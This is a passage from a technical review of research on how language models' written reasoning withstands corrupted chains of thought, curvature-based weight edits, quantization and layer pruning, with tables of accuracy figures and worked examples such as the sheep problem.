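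Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of written steps to recovery, in which a model produces wrong tokens in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer. They did not count how often this happened. Two 2026 studies tested recovery by corrupting the written text. They did not intervene on the model's weights or activations, so they show only how an undamaged model responds to written errors.

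In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models correct and corrupted partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked the models to finish them. They used 100 problems for each type of corruption. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the correct to the corrupted partial solutions.

| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 235B |
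|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | −18.0 | −58 | −35 | −3 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −7 | −7 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | −3 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong arithmetic did the most harm, especially in small models. In one case the text contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 without correcting it. Gemini 3 Flash, given a different wrong result, labeled it a typo and recalculated. The results for units are less reliable because many questions don't specify which unit the answer should use. All the partial solutions came from the dataset, so the experiment didn't test how well models recover from errors in their own writing.

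von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did use the models' own chains. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted material such as a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

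Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. Even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time. Von Recum and colleagues selected problems that every model could solve, so models may recover less often on harder ones.

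Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". In ordinary chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose after most interruptions. Rewriting the chain in a more assertive style, without changing its content, reduced the share to about 8%. The rewrite lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the insertion of false statements. A disturbance can therefore weaken recovery without introducing an error.

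The models paid for recovery with longer chains:

- After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in the original chain.
- After a Wikipedia passage, the increase ranged from 53% to 665%, with the largest in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.
- Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 390% more after a wrong step, but also about 400% more after a correct one, so its extra text was not specific to errors.

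The two studies differ in how often models recovered, probably in part because von Recum and colleagues tested models trained for long reasoning. The hardware experiment used ordinary instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, closer to Llama 3.1 8B, which lost more than a third of its accuracy after one wrong equation. If the hardware experiment's models recovered about as often as Llama, a total loss of 0.2% from computational faults would mean that fewer than one fault in 100 produced a wrong equation. Recovery would then explain only a small part of the result. Most faults would have been harmless because they left the important tokens unchanged, either because token choice filtered out the error or because the fault hit a word that did not matter.

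Recovery also depends on which model continues the chain. When von Recum and colleagues swapped models after an interruption 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases from chains that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun. The small model recovered in 67.1% of cases from QwQ's chains, close to its 65.3% on its own. After a computational fault, the weights are intact, so an undamaged model writes the rest of the solution, though it may still read corrupted activations. A memory fault persists, so the model uses the same wrong weight in every attempt to correct the error.

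## Weight edits and low precision that impair calculation

Researchers change whole weight matrices to remove something a model has learned or to fit the model into less memory. Two research groups reported in 2025 that such changes can harm arithmetic more than most other abilities. Both tested word problems only with written steps, so their results show where written solutions go wrong but not whether the changes would have harmed direct answers more.

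### How the curvature edit works

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from reciting passages memorised from its training text. They mainly tested OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and openly available training data.

The method uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is highly curved in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise quickly, and flat if the change barely affects the loss.

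A small change to the right weights stops a model from reciting a memorised passage exactly, so the loss on that passage curves sharply along some directions in the weights. These directions differ between passages, and each affects only a few, so the loss averaged over a large sample of text looks flat along them. The average loss stays curved along directions that many texts rely on. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised passages first.

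A full table of curvature would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. Record the activations that enter W and the gradients at its output, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each output.
2. Multiply each list of activations by itself, entry by entry, and average the products in a matrix A. Do the same with the gradients to get a matrix G.
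3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Those of A (v_j) are the main patterns in the input, and their eigenvalues (μ_j) measure how strong each pattern is. Those of G (u_i, with eigenvalues λ_i) do the same for the gradients.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns. The component for pair (i, j) responds to input pattern v_j by producing output pattern u_i, its size is C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j, and its curvature is λ_i × μ_j.
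5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until together they hold 60% of the total. Set the rest to zero and rebuild W.

Suppose that G has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. The first component holds 50% of the total curvature and the first two hold 75%, so a threshold of 60% of total curvature keeps the first two components and removes the other two.

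Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. They chose these layers and the threshold by testing many combinations on memorised passages. The edit persists, so it affects every token the model reads or writes.

### Which abilities survived

The edit removed most recitation, left logical reasoning almost intact, and had an intermediate effect on arithmetic and factual recall. The table gives retention for each type of task, with one example of accuracy before and after the edit.

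| Type of task | Retention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Arithmetic-heavy tasks | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

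GSM8K, at 66%, is at the bottom of the arithmetic range. The paper also tested sums and differences of two-digit numbers, with five examples in the prompt and no other context, so the model presumably answered at once. Its text gives no separate figure for these problems. In *Surprising*, Kellogg (2025) lists the three arithmetic bars in the paper's chart as GSM8K, the mathematics part of the MMLU-Pro test, and the two-digit problems. MMLU-Pro mathematics kept about 68%, so the 74% at the top of the range must belong to the two-digit problems.

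Direct two-digit sums kept 74% of their accuracy, while GSM8K word problems with written steps kept 66%. A word problem usually needs several calculations, so this larger loss doesn't show that the written steps made the damage worse. If each calculation independently kept 74% of its accuracy, a problem with three of them would keep only 41%. Keeping 66% over three calculations corresponds to about 87% per calculation. Either the written steps helped, the calculations in GSM8K were easier than the two-digit sums, or the errors clustered in a few problems.

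Results on BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, help to distinguish damage to calculation from damage to written reasoning. The edit lowered the model's score from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, but by an average of only 1 percentage point on the other 25 tasks. The paper includes a solution to a Boolean problem with written steps, and if the other tasks used the same format, the edit did little harm to the model's ability to write out its reasoning. The model's score on Boolean expressions rose by 4.8 points, which may be chance, since that is only 12 of about 250 questions.

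MMLU-Pro scores show a similar divide between subjects. They stayed at about 26% in computer science but fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics and from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry. Most questions on the test have ten options, and correcting for guessing lowers the share of the mathematics score that was retained from 68% to about 44%, although this ratio is unstable when scores are so close to chance.

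General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that switches off individual MLP weights after training on passages to be forgotten. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and BalancedSubnet had a slightly larger effect. But the model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 27.2% on multistep arithmetic with BalancedSubnet. The flat directions seem to matter more for arithmetic than the weights BalancedSubnet selects.

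It is less clear why arithmetic depends on them. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it needs for few texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so the headline of Kellogg's post, that mathematics requires a lot of memorisation, goes further than the evidence.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The TriviaQA results come close to a full four-score test, with a Wikipedia page in place of written steps. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points without the page and by 4.0 points with it. Having the answer in the text therefore reduced the absolute loss by 9.2 points and the relative loss by about 12 points.

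That page came from outside the model. In a closed-book multi-hop question, the model must recall the first fact before writing it down, and the edit damages recall. Written steps could therefore protect the later use of a fact in this way, but not its initial recall.

Accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. The paper sorts 26 kinds of relation by a rough measure of how often they occur in training text. Accuracy on the most common, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. If the same is true of arithmetic, written steps might help by breaking a problem into small, common sums. This remains a guess, because Merullo and colleagues do not break down their arithmetic results by the size or frequency of the numbers.

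### The sheep problem

One GSM8K problem shows how the edited model can go wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total number of sheep.

The intact model writes that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same steps and sets up the same final sum, but it gives the total as 220 and repeats that number as its answer.

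The example shows that a weight edit can impair a calculation while leaving the written plan intact. The edited model chose the right operations in the right order and copied the right numbers into the last line; its only error was in the addition. The numbers 20, 80 and 160 were in the text, but the model still had to add them internally, using the damaged weights. The solution included no check of the total before the model repeated it.

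Merullo and colleagues note that other solutions from the edited model differ more from the originals than this one does. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from the team's employer, Goodfire, attributes the lower mathematics scores largely to arithmetic errors, based on this example and similar ones. Neither text gives the number of new failures that contain a correct plan with a wrong calculation.

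The example also doesn't show how the edited model would have answered without written steps. It would have had to do two multiplications and an addition internally, which even the intact model might have failed to do.

### What direct answers would have to score

The paper doesn't report GSM8K scores for direct answers, so it gives only two of the four scores needed to measure protection. With written steps, the edit lowered the score by 22.8 percentage points. Absolute protection would be positive only if the edit lowered the direct-answer score by more than that, which is impossible if the intact model scores below 22.8% when answering directly. The largest PaLM, an older but much bigger model, scored 17.9% when answering directly.

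Relative protection would be positive if direct answers kept less than 66% of their accuracy. This is plausible because direct answers rely on the same damaged arithmetic without the help of written intermediate results. However, some direct calculations kept more than 66% of their accuracy on two-digit problems.

To settle the question, researchers could run GSM8K on the intact and edited models with an instruction to output only the number. They could also give the models the correct equations and ask only for the results. If the edited model failed as often with the equations as without them, the edit would have damaged calculation rather than planning.

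### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory. In the simplest version, a weight stored with b bits can take 2^b evenly spaced values, and the gap between neighbouring values is

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

If the weights lie between −0.75 and 0.75, 4-bit quantization rounds each one to the nearest of 16 values spaced 0.1 apart, so a weight changes by at most 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values about 0.006 apart, and a weight changes by at most about 0.003. Quantization makes a small change to nearly all weights in the model, whereas the curvature edit removes selected components of a few matrices.

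In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using three quantization methods. AWQ and GPTQ store weights with 4 bits, while SmoothQuant uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. AWQ rescales the weights based on the activations they multiply, then rounds them. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

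The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. In cells with two numbers, the first is for AWQ and the second for GPTQ.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, 4-bit | MATH, intact | MATH, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 79.5% / 78.9% | 50.7% | 46.4% / 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.6% | 39.1% / 39.6% | 20.6% | 16.2% / 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0% | 86.5% / 85.1% | 72.5% | 69.8% / 69.6% |
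| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68.2% | 61.1% / 59.9% | 43.7% | 25.6% / 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.4% | 27.1% / 26.6% | 24.0% | 8.0% / 7.2% |

Small models lost far more than large ones, and every model in the table lost a larger share of its accuracy on MATH than on GSM8K. With 8 bits, the losses nearly disappeared, and the largest drop on GSM8K was 1.8 points, for the smallest Qwen model.

These results could be explained if choosing a token filters out small disturbances and large models choose their tokens more confidently than small ones. Li and colleagues did not measure this confidence, so this is only one possible explanation.

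The paper also reports losses of up to 100% on AIME, the competition test, but these amount to only a few problems. Of the 90 problems used, Llama 3.1 8B solved nine before quantization, one after AWQ and five after GPTQ. Several smaller models solved only two to four before quantization, so the share they still solved afterward is almost meaningless.

### Written arithmetic beside direct knowledge questions

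Li and colleagues asked for numbered steps on all the mathematics problems and never tested direct answers on them. They found that quantized Qwen2.5 models lost less on general tests, most of them multiple-choice, than on mathematics. The average relative loss was 4.1% on the harder of two science exams and 13.2% on GSM8K. Part of this gap comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Their results on MMLU allow a closer check, although the team had first fine-tuned these models to write steps in a fixed format. The comparison here assumes that the models answered MMLU questions directly, as is usual, and corrects for guessing. Under AWQ, Llama 3.2 1B kept 91% of its accuracy on both MMLU and GSM8K. The 3B and 8B Llama models kept slightly more on GSM8K (99% and 100%) than on MMLU (95% and 96%), while the smallest Qwen model kept clearly less on GSM8K (65%) than on MMLU (86%).

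Low precision therefore doesn't always harm written arithmetic more than direct recall of knowledge. This comparison doesn't measure whether chain-of-thought protects arithmetic, but it is evidence against a general claim that written solutions are more fragile. In the Llama models, GSM8K looks more vulnerable in the raw scores only at 1 billion parameters, and the correction removes that difference.

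Three Qwen3 models that write long reasoning by default also lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points of accuracy on MATH with 4-bit weights. The models have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so either their size or their long reasoning may explain the small losses. Li and colleagues did not test the same quantized models with reasoning switched off and an instruction to answer at once, which would have separated the two explanations.

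### Which mistakes become more common

To find out how solutions failed, Li and colleagues sorted the first mistake in each wrong solution into four categories:

- Conceptual errors, in which the model misunderstands the problem or overlooks a condition.
- Method errors, in which it applies the wrong procedure or formula.
- Execution errors, in which it makes a mistake in arithmetic or in handling symbols.
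- Reasoning errors, in which one step does not follow from another.

DeepSeek-R1 and four other language models judged each solution, and human annotators decided the cases where too few of the models agreed. The wrong total in the sheep problem would count as an execution error.

Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly increases method and execution errors, but they compared failures on different sets of problems. They counted every failure by the intact models, but counted failures by the quantized models only on problems that the intact version had solved. The intact models' failures therefore include many on problems far beyond their ability.

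The 8-bit results provide a better comparison, because 8-bit storage hardly changed overall accuracy. The shares below combine the paper's counts for five models and exclude Qwen2.5 7B and 0.5B, whose 8-bit counts are identical in every category and may contain a copying error.

| | Conceptual | Method | Execution | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact models, all failures | 60% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
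| 4-bit models, new failures | 60% | 17% | 21% | 1% |
| 8-bit models, new failures | 58% | 18% | 22% | 2% |

The mix of error types among new failures is almost the same at 4 bits and 8 bits. Llama 3.1 8B failed 369 problems at 8 bits that it had solved when intact, yet its accuracy on MATH fell by less than half a point, so it presumably solved nearly as many that it had previously failed. The larger share of method and execution errors may therefore be typical of borderline problems, which a model solves on one run and misses on another.

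Measured by the number of errors in each category, calculation again did not deteriorate faster than understanding. When precision fell from 8 bits to 4, conceptual errors on newly failed problems rose by 57%, while method errors and execution errors each rose by 44%.

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, which used the same four categories but covered only Llama models on MATH. They wrote that quantization mainly harms conceptual and computational reasoning, and their case studies suggested that multiplication suffered most. In that version, they classified all the quantized models' mistakes, including those on problems the intact model also got wrong.

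The categories are hard to apply. In one problem, a quantized model had to divide 28/3 by 4 and wrote 7 instead of 7/3. One judge called this an execution error, two called it a method error and two a conceptual error. The instructions also favour conceptual errors, because a mistake that fits several categories goes into whichever is listed first, and conceptual errors are at the top of the list. Reasoning errors are nearly absent also because of the procedure, since Li and colleagues recorded only the first mistake and reasoning errors tend to come later.

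Low precision can also affect how a model sets up an equation. When asked which value of c gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1, the intact Llama 3.1 8B moved c to the other side, set 34 − c equal to 1 and got 33. The 4-bit version left c on the left, wrongly set −34 + c equal to 1, and then added correctly to get 35. In the sheep problem, the equation was right and the error was in the sum.

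Some of the lost ability was easy to recover. Li and colleagues cut wrong solutions off at the first mistake, had larger models complete them correctly, and trained the quantized models to prefer the corrected versions. For some models, as few as 332 examples and a few minutes of training were enough. Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ rose from 29.6% to 36.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, above the full-precision version's 32.4%. The smallest Qwen model did not recover on GSM8K. Its AWQ version scored 27.9% before training and 26.4% after, compared with 43.0% at full precision.

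## Removing layers: word problems against knowledge tests

Layer pruning deletes whole layers, so every token passes through a shallower model. Writing out steps might make up for the lost depth, but the pruned model has to write them. Pruned models can often still answer knowledge questions when they can no longer solve word problems, and researchers disagree about why. The clearest comparison of written steps with direct answers uses MMLU rather than arithmetic.

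### Two explanations from 2024

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a block that barely changes the stream should do little harm when it is gone. To find such a block, they compared the stream entering it (x) with the stream leaving it (y) at the last token of a text:

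d = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (|x| |y|))

The distance d is 0 if the vectors entering and leaving a block of layers point in the same direction, and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest average distance and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the join by training the model briefly on ordinary web text. Most of the blocks they removed were deep in the model, though the last layer usually mattered.

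On MMLU with direct answers, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Yet the healed models' predictions of ordinary text got worse with every layer removed, so the missing layers must have done something that MMLU does not measure.

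Gromov and colleagues proposed two explanations. Deep layers might carry out harder computations, such as reasoning, or they might matter when a model has to generate many tokens before answering. To decide between the two, they pruned Llama-2-70B and tested it on three benchmarks:

- On GSM8K, with written steps, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers.
- On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage and writes nothing, accuracy also fell at once.
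- On MMLU with written steps, accuracy was fairly flat at first, much as it was with direct answers.

MMLU with written steps did not decline immediately, even though every token of the chain passes through the pruned model, and HellaSwag did not hold up. Both results favour the first explanation, because long generation alone should have produced the opposite.

Long generation may still hurt accuracy on GSM8K. One wrong number usually ruins an arithmetic solution, whereas a mistake in a chain of thought about a knowledge question may not change which option the model chooses. Gromov and colleagues didn't test direct answers to the GSM8K problems, only written-out solutions, so their results can't show how much of the loss came from long generation.

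HellaSwag may also be a poor example of a reasoning task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing an early layer lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, but removing a middle or late one hardly changed it. Both results can be right, since small losses from single layers may add up when a whole block is removed.

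### MMLU as a test of protection

Gromov and colleagues' experiment covers all four conditions needed to measure protection on MMLU. However, the intact model scored about 69% when it answered directly and only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning. The usual correction for guessing lowers these scores to about 59% and 24%.

Written steps therefore gave no advantage that pruning could preserve or destroy. If the chain contributed little to the answer, damaging the chain would also have little effect on the answer, and the flat curve would not show how well the pruned model reasons in writing.

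The low starting score for written steps can also make them look protective. Suppose heavy pruning lowers both scores to 25%. Direct answering has then lost 44 points and written steps only 18, so absolute protection is +26 points. Relative protection is also positive, because raw retention is 36% for direct answers and 58% for written steps. But the model is guessing in both conditions and has kept none of its knowledge. Before scores collapse, the two curves have similar shapes and give no clear sign that either way of answering is better protected.

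A second experiment, on MMLU, suggests that removing layers does more harm when models generate text. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage when the test was scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. Removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to generate text until it reached an answer.

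This seems to contradict the flat curve for Llama-2-70B, but the studies used different models and tasks. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers can presumably lose some layers with less harm than an 8-billion-parameter model with 32. Song and colleagues describe the task only as open-ended generation, so it is unclear how much reasoning the models wrote. Some of the drops may come from answers in the wrong format rather than faulty reasoning.

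### Which layers matter

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) also removed one layer at a time, here from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each pruned model on GSM8K, the programming tasks of HumanEval+, and XSUM, which asks for a short summary of a news article.

Removing some layers did little harm, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+, though the layers that mattered differed between models. Summaries stayed largely stable unless removing a layer garbled the model's text in general. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) similarly reports that losses on GSM8K and MATH-500 were concentrated in particular layers. In the Qwen models tested, removing layer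 23 caused the largest loss. The same layers remained critical after different kinds of further training.

Removing layer 23 from Qwen also made the model fail much more often to close parentheses correctly in code. This task has little to do with mathematics, so the layer may support several kinds of exact symbol handling rather than a general ability to reason.

A damaged model could fail these tasks only because it repeats itself or becomes incoherent. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition and found that it explained only part of the problem. Around the sharp drops in accuracy in Qwen and Llama, the text was still largely normal. In Mistral, removing layer 24 caused a lot of repetition but no matching loss of accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself.

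### Simple sums without a chain

One of the pruned models' mistakes resembles the wrong total in the sheep problem. Gary has four chickens and later eight times as many, each chicken lays six eggs a day, and the question asks how many eggs they lay per week. The pruned model chose the right operations but made two calculation errors. It correctly found 32 chickens, then wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. The right answer is 1,344.

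Shrestha and colleagues tested calculation without a chain of thought on 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They examined only the first token of the answer, recording how far the log-probability of the correct digit fell after pruning and whether that digit still ranked first.

Removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures, and these drops coincided with those on GSM8K. The model had to produce only one token, so errors in a long text cannot explain the drops. Pruning had damaged the model's ability to calculate, which probably explains many of its failures on word problems.

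However, even this small problem takes two calculations. A model that answers immediately has to work out 12 internally before it can subtract 6. The intact Llama got only about 60% of the problems right. The pruned model may have lost the ability to add, or it may have had too few layers left to finish the second step.

Writing "7 + 5 = 12" first would give the second step its own forward pass. If accuracy then recovered, the written steps would have made up for the missing layer. Shrestha and colleagues tested only direct answers on these sums, so their experiment locates the damage but doesn't measure whether written steps protect against it.

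Copying from text seems to survive the loss of a layer better than calculation does. Song and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to retrieve the value paired with a given key. Accuracy fell by up to 80 points when they removed one of the first few layers, but stayed nearly perfect when they removed any later one. A model that has written a correct intermediate result should therefore usually be able to find it again, even if the next calculation fails.

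In another of their tests, Llama answered science questions with or without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence raised its accuracy and reduced the loss of accuracy from pruning at almost every layer, especially the middle and deep ones. The evidence came from outside the model, as did the Wikipedia pages in the weight-edit experiment.

### How much retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues next removed about a quarter of each model's layers and retrained each pruned model on the intact model's answers to a large set of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the datasets.

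The table shows retention after retraining on prompts from Dolci, a collection of instruction data. The MMLU scores are for direct answers.

| Model | MMLU, raw | MMLU, corrected for guessing | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 83% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 31% | 33% |

Gemma, Llama and Mistral kept much more of their accuracy on MMLU than on GSM8K. Before correction for guessing, Mistral kept 91% of its accuracy on MMLU and 40% on GSM8K. Qwen's raw scores show a similar gap, but it disappears after the correction. Removing layers therefore doesn't always damage written arithmetic more than direct recall of knowledge.

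Training on GSM8K itself did not close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the pruned models on solutions that the intact models had written for the benchmark's training problems:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after GSM8K training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

The paper presents this as a more favourable test of recovery because the training matches the task. But two of the models did better after training on the general Dolci prompts, with Llama reaching 60.1% and Mistral about 18%. A version of Mistral with seven layers removed later reached 28.5% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The remaining losses therefore depend partly on how the pruned model is trained, and the paper does not claim that full recovery is impossible.

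This study's results also suggest that pruning harms a model's ability to write out a solution more than its ability to do the arithmetic in it. Before retraining, models missing a quarter of their layers still got an average of 29% of the one-token sums right, while Llama and Qwen solved almost no GSM8K problems. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't help a model that can't write a coherent solution.

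A model retrained for much longer shows the reverse pattern. Nvidia's Minitron has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and learned from the intact model on about 94 billion tokens of text. On the one-token sums it scored 13%, compared with 58% for the original. It therefore kept 22% of the original's accuracy and did little better than guessing among ten digits. On GSM8K, after further training by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9%, or 49% of the original's accuracy.

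Written solutions kept a larger share of their accuracy than direct sums did, which looks like relative protection. But the two involve different problems, and the 13% appears to come from before the last round of training. Shrestha and colleagues say only that the model failed to recover its arithmetic afterwards. They also treat Minitron as suggestive evidence because its makers chose the layers and training data differently.

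### Models trained to reason at length

Training a model to write longer reasoning could reduce the harm from removing layers. Song and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, which allows long reasoning, with the same model in non-thinking mode and with Llama-3.1-8B. They removed one layer at a time and tested each version on GSM8K with eight example problems in the prompt.

They conclude that models with explicit training in written reasoning are more robust. They show this advantage in curves but give no figure for it in the text. It may be modest, because removing a middle or deep layer caused sharp drops in every version. In separate tests with one or four examples, removing certain layers lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than 50 percentage points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove.

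Song and colleagues describe the model with thinking mode off as having weaker chain-of-thought ability, so it presumably still wrote out solutions rather than answering directly. Because both modes use the same weights, the comparison is a useful test of longer against shorter reasoning, but it cannot show what happens when the model writes no steps.

A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning may have the same problem. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) found that recent small models did about as well on GSM8K with a plain question as with a request for step-by-step reasoning. They suggest that training has already taught these models to reason in steps without being asked. An experimenter who wants a direct answer has to forbid the steps, as Sun and colleagues did in the hardware experiment, and check that the model complies.

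The effect of reasoning training can also be tested by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's version of it, which was trained on long solutions from DeepSeek's R1 model. With written steps, both versions lost 60 points or more on GSM8K in the worst cases. The DeepSeek version was slightly more robust to the removal of deep layers but was still vulnerable to the removal of early and middle ones.

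*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers could eliminate the accuracy gained from test-time scaling, which means letting a model do more work on each answer, for example by writing a longer chain. Scores on knowledge tasks stayed stable, and a small amount of retraining did little to restore the lost gain.

If the gain from longer reasoning disappears, long chains have lost more percentage points than short ones, which is the opposite of absolute protection. However, the comparison is again between longer and shorter written reasoning, not between written reasoning and a direct answer.

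The pruned models in that study fell into loops, tried fewer approaches and reflected less on their own work. The drop in reflection could be especially harmful, because von Recum and colleagues found that models' corrections of wrong steps often come just after expressions of doubt.

### Depth and the number of hops

Removing layers should harm direct answers more if harder questions need more depth. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested whether models use more layers for harder questions. They wrote short family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by the start of a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The stories took 2 to 10 hops to resolve, and the answer was always a single token, so the model had to work it out without written steps.

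The first method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output stage to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict there. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to the shorter stories began to emerge several layers before those to the longer ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and answered poorly in general.

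They also used activation patching on stories in which they had changed one relationship. In longer stories, the models generally began to pass information between tokens at earlier layers, so they used more of their depth to combine the facts.

Curth and colleagues call the evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited. They suggest that two studies from 2025 found no adjustment of depth to difficulty because those studies averaged over many tokens and controlled difficulty less closely. The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of smaller models on the family stories. However, those models did worse on stories longer than those in their training data, perhaps because they had no spare layers left.

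These findings give a reason to expect chain-of-thought prompting to protect performance on multi-hop questions when layers are removed. A pruned model might have too few layers to answer a question about a five-hop story at once, but enough to handle each hop in a separate pass if it writes down the relationships one by one. Curth and colleagues did not remove any layers or let the models write steps, so nobody has confirmed this prediction on their task.

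### Longer reasoning after pruning

Pruned models sometimes write more than intact ones, and the extra text could help make up for the damage. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. They kept every layer and attention head but removed 4,338 of the 18,944 neurons in each MLP block, about 20% of the parameters in the model's layers. They chose neurons with little effect on the model's own chains of thought.

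| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 87.6% | 92.9% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy, pruned | 85.7% | 89.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasoning tokens, intact | 386 | 3,274 | 13,550 |
| Reasoning tokens, pruned | 799 | 3,780 | 16,909 |

On GSM8K, the pruned model wrote more than twice as much and lost only 1.9 points. Almost all the extra text came from solutions that the model finished, not from a few that ran on without ending. On AIME, the competition test, it wrote about 25% more and still lost 14.0 points. The share of AIME attempts that reached the 32,768-token limit rose by 13.1 points to 21.4%.

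One would expect this pattern if longer reasoning compensated for damage. The model has plenty of room to check a step or try again on an easy problem. Hard problems already take the intact model thousands of tokens, so attempts reach the token limit more often, and each step is also harder to repair.

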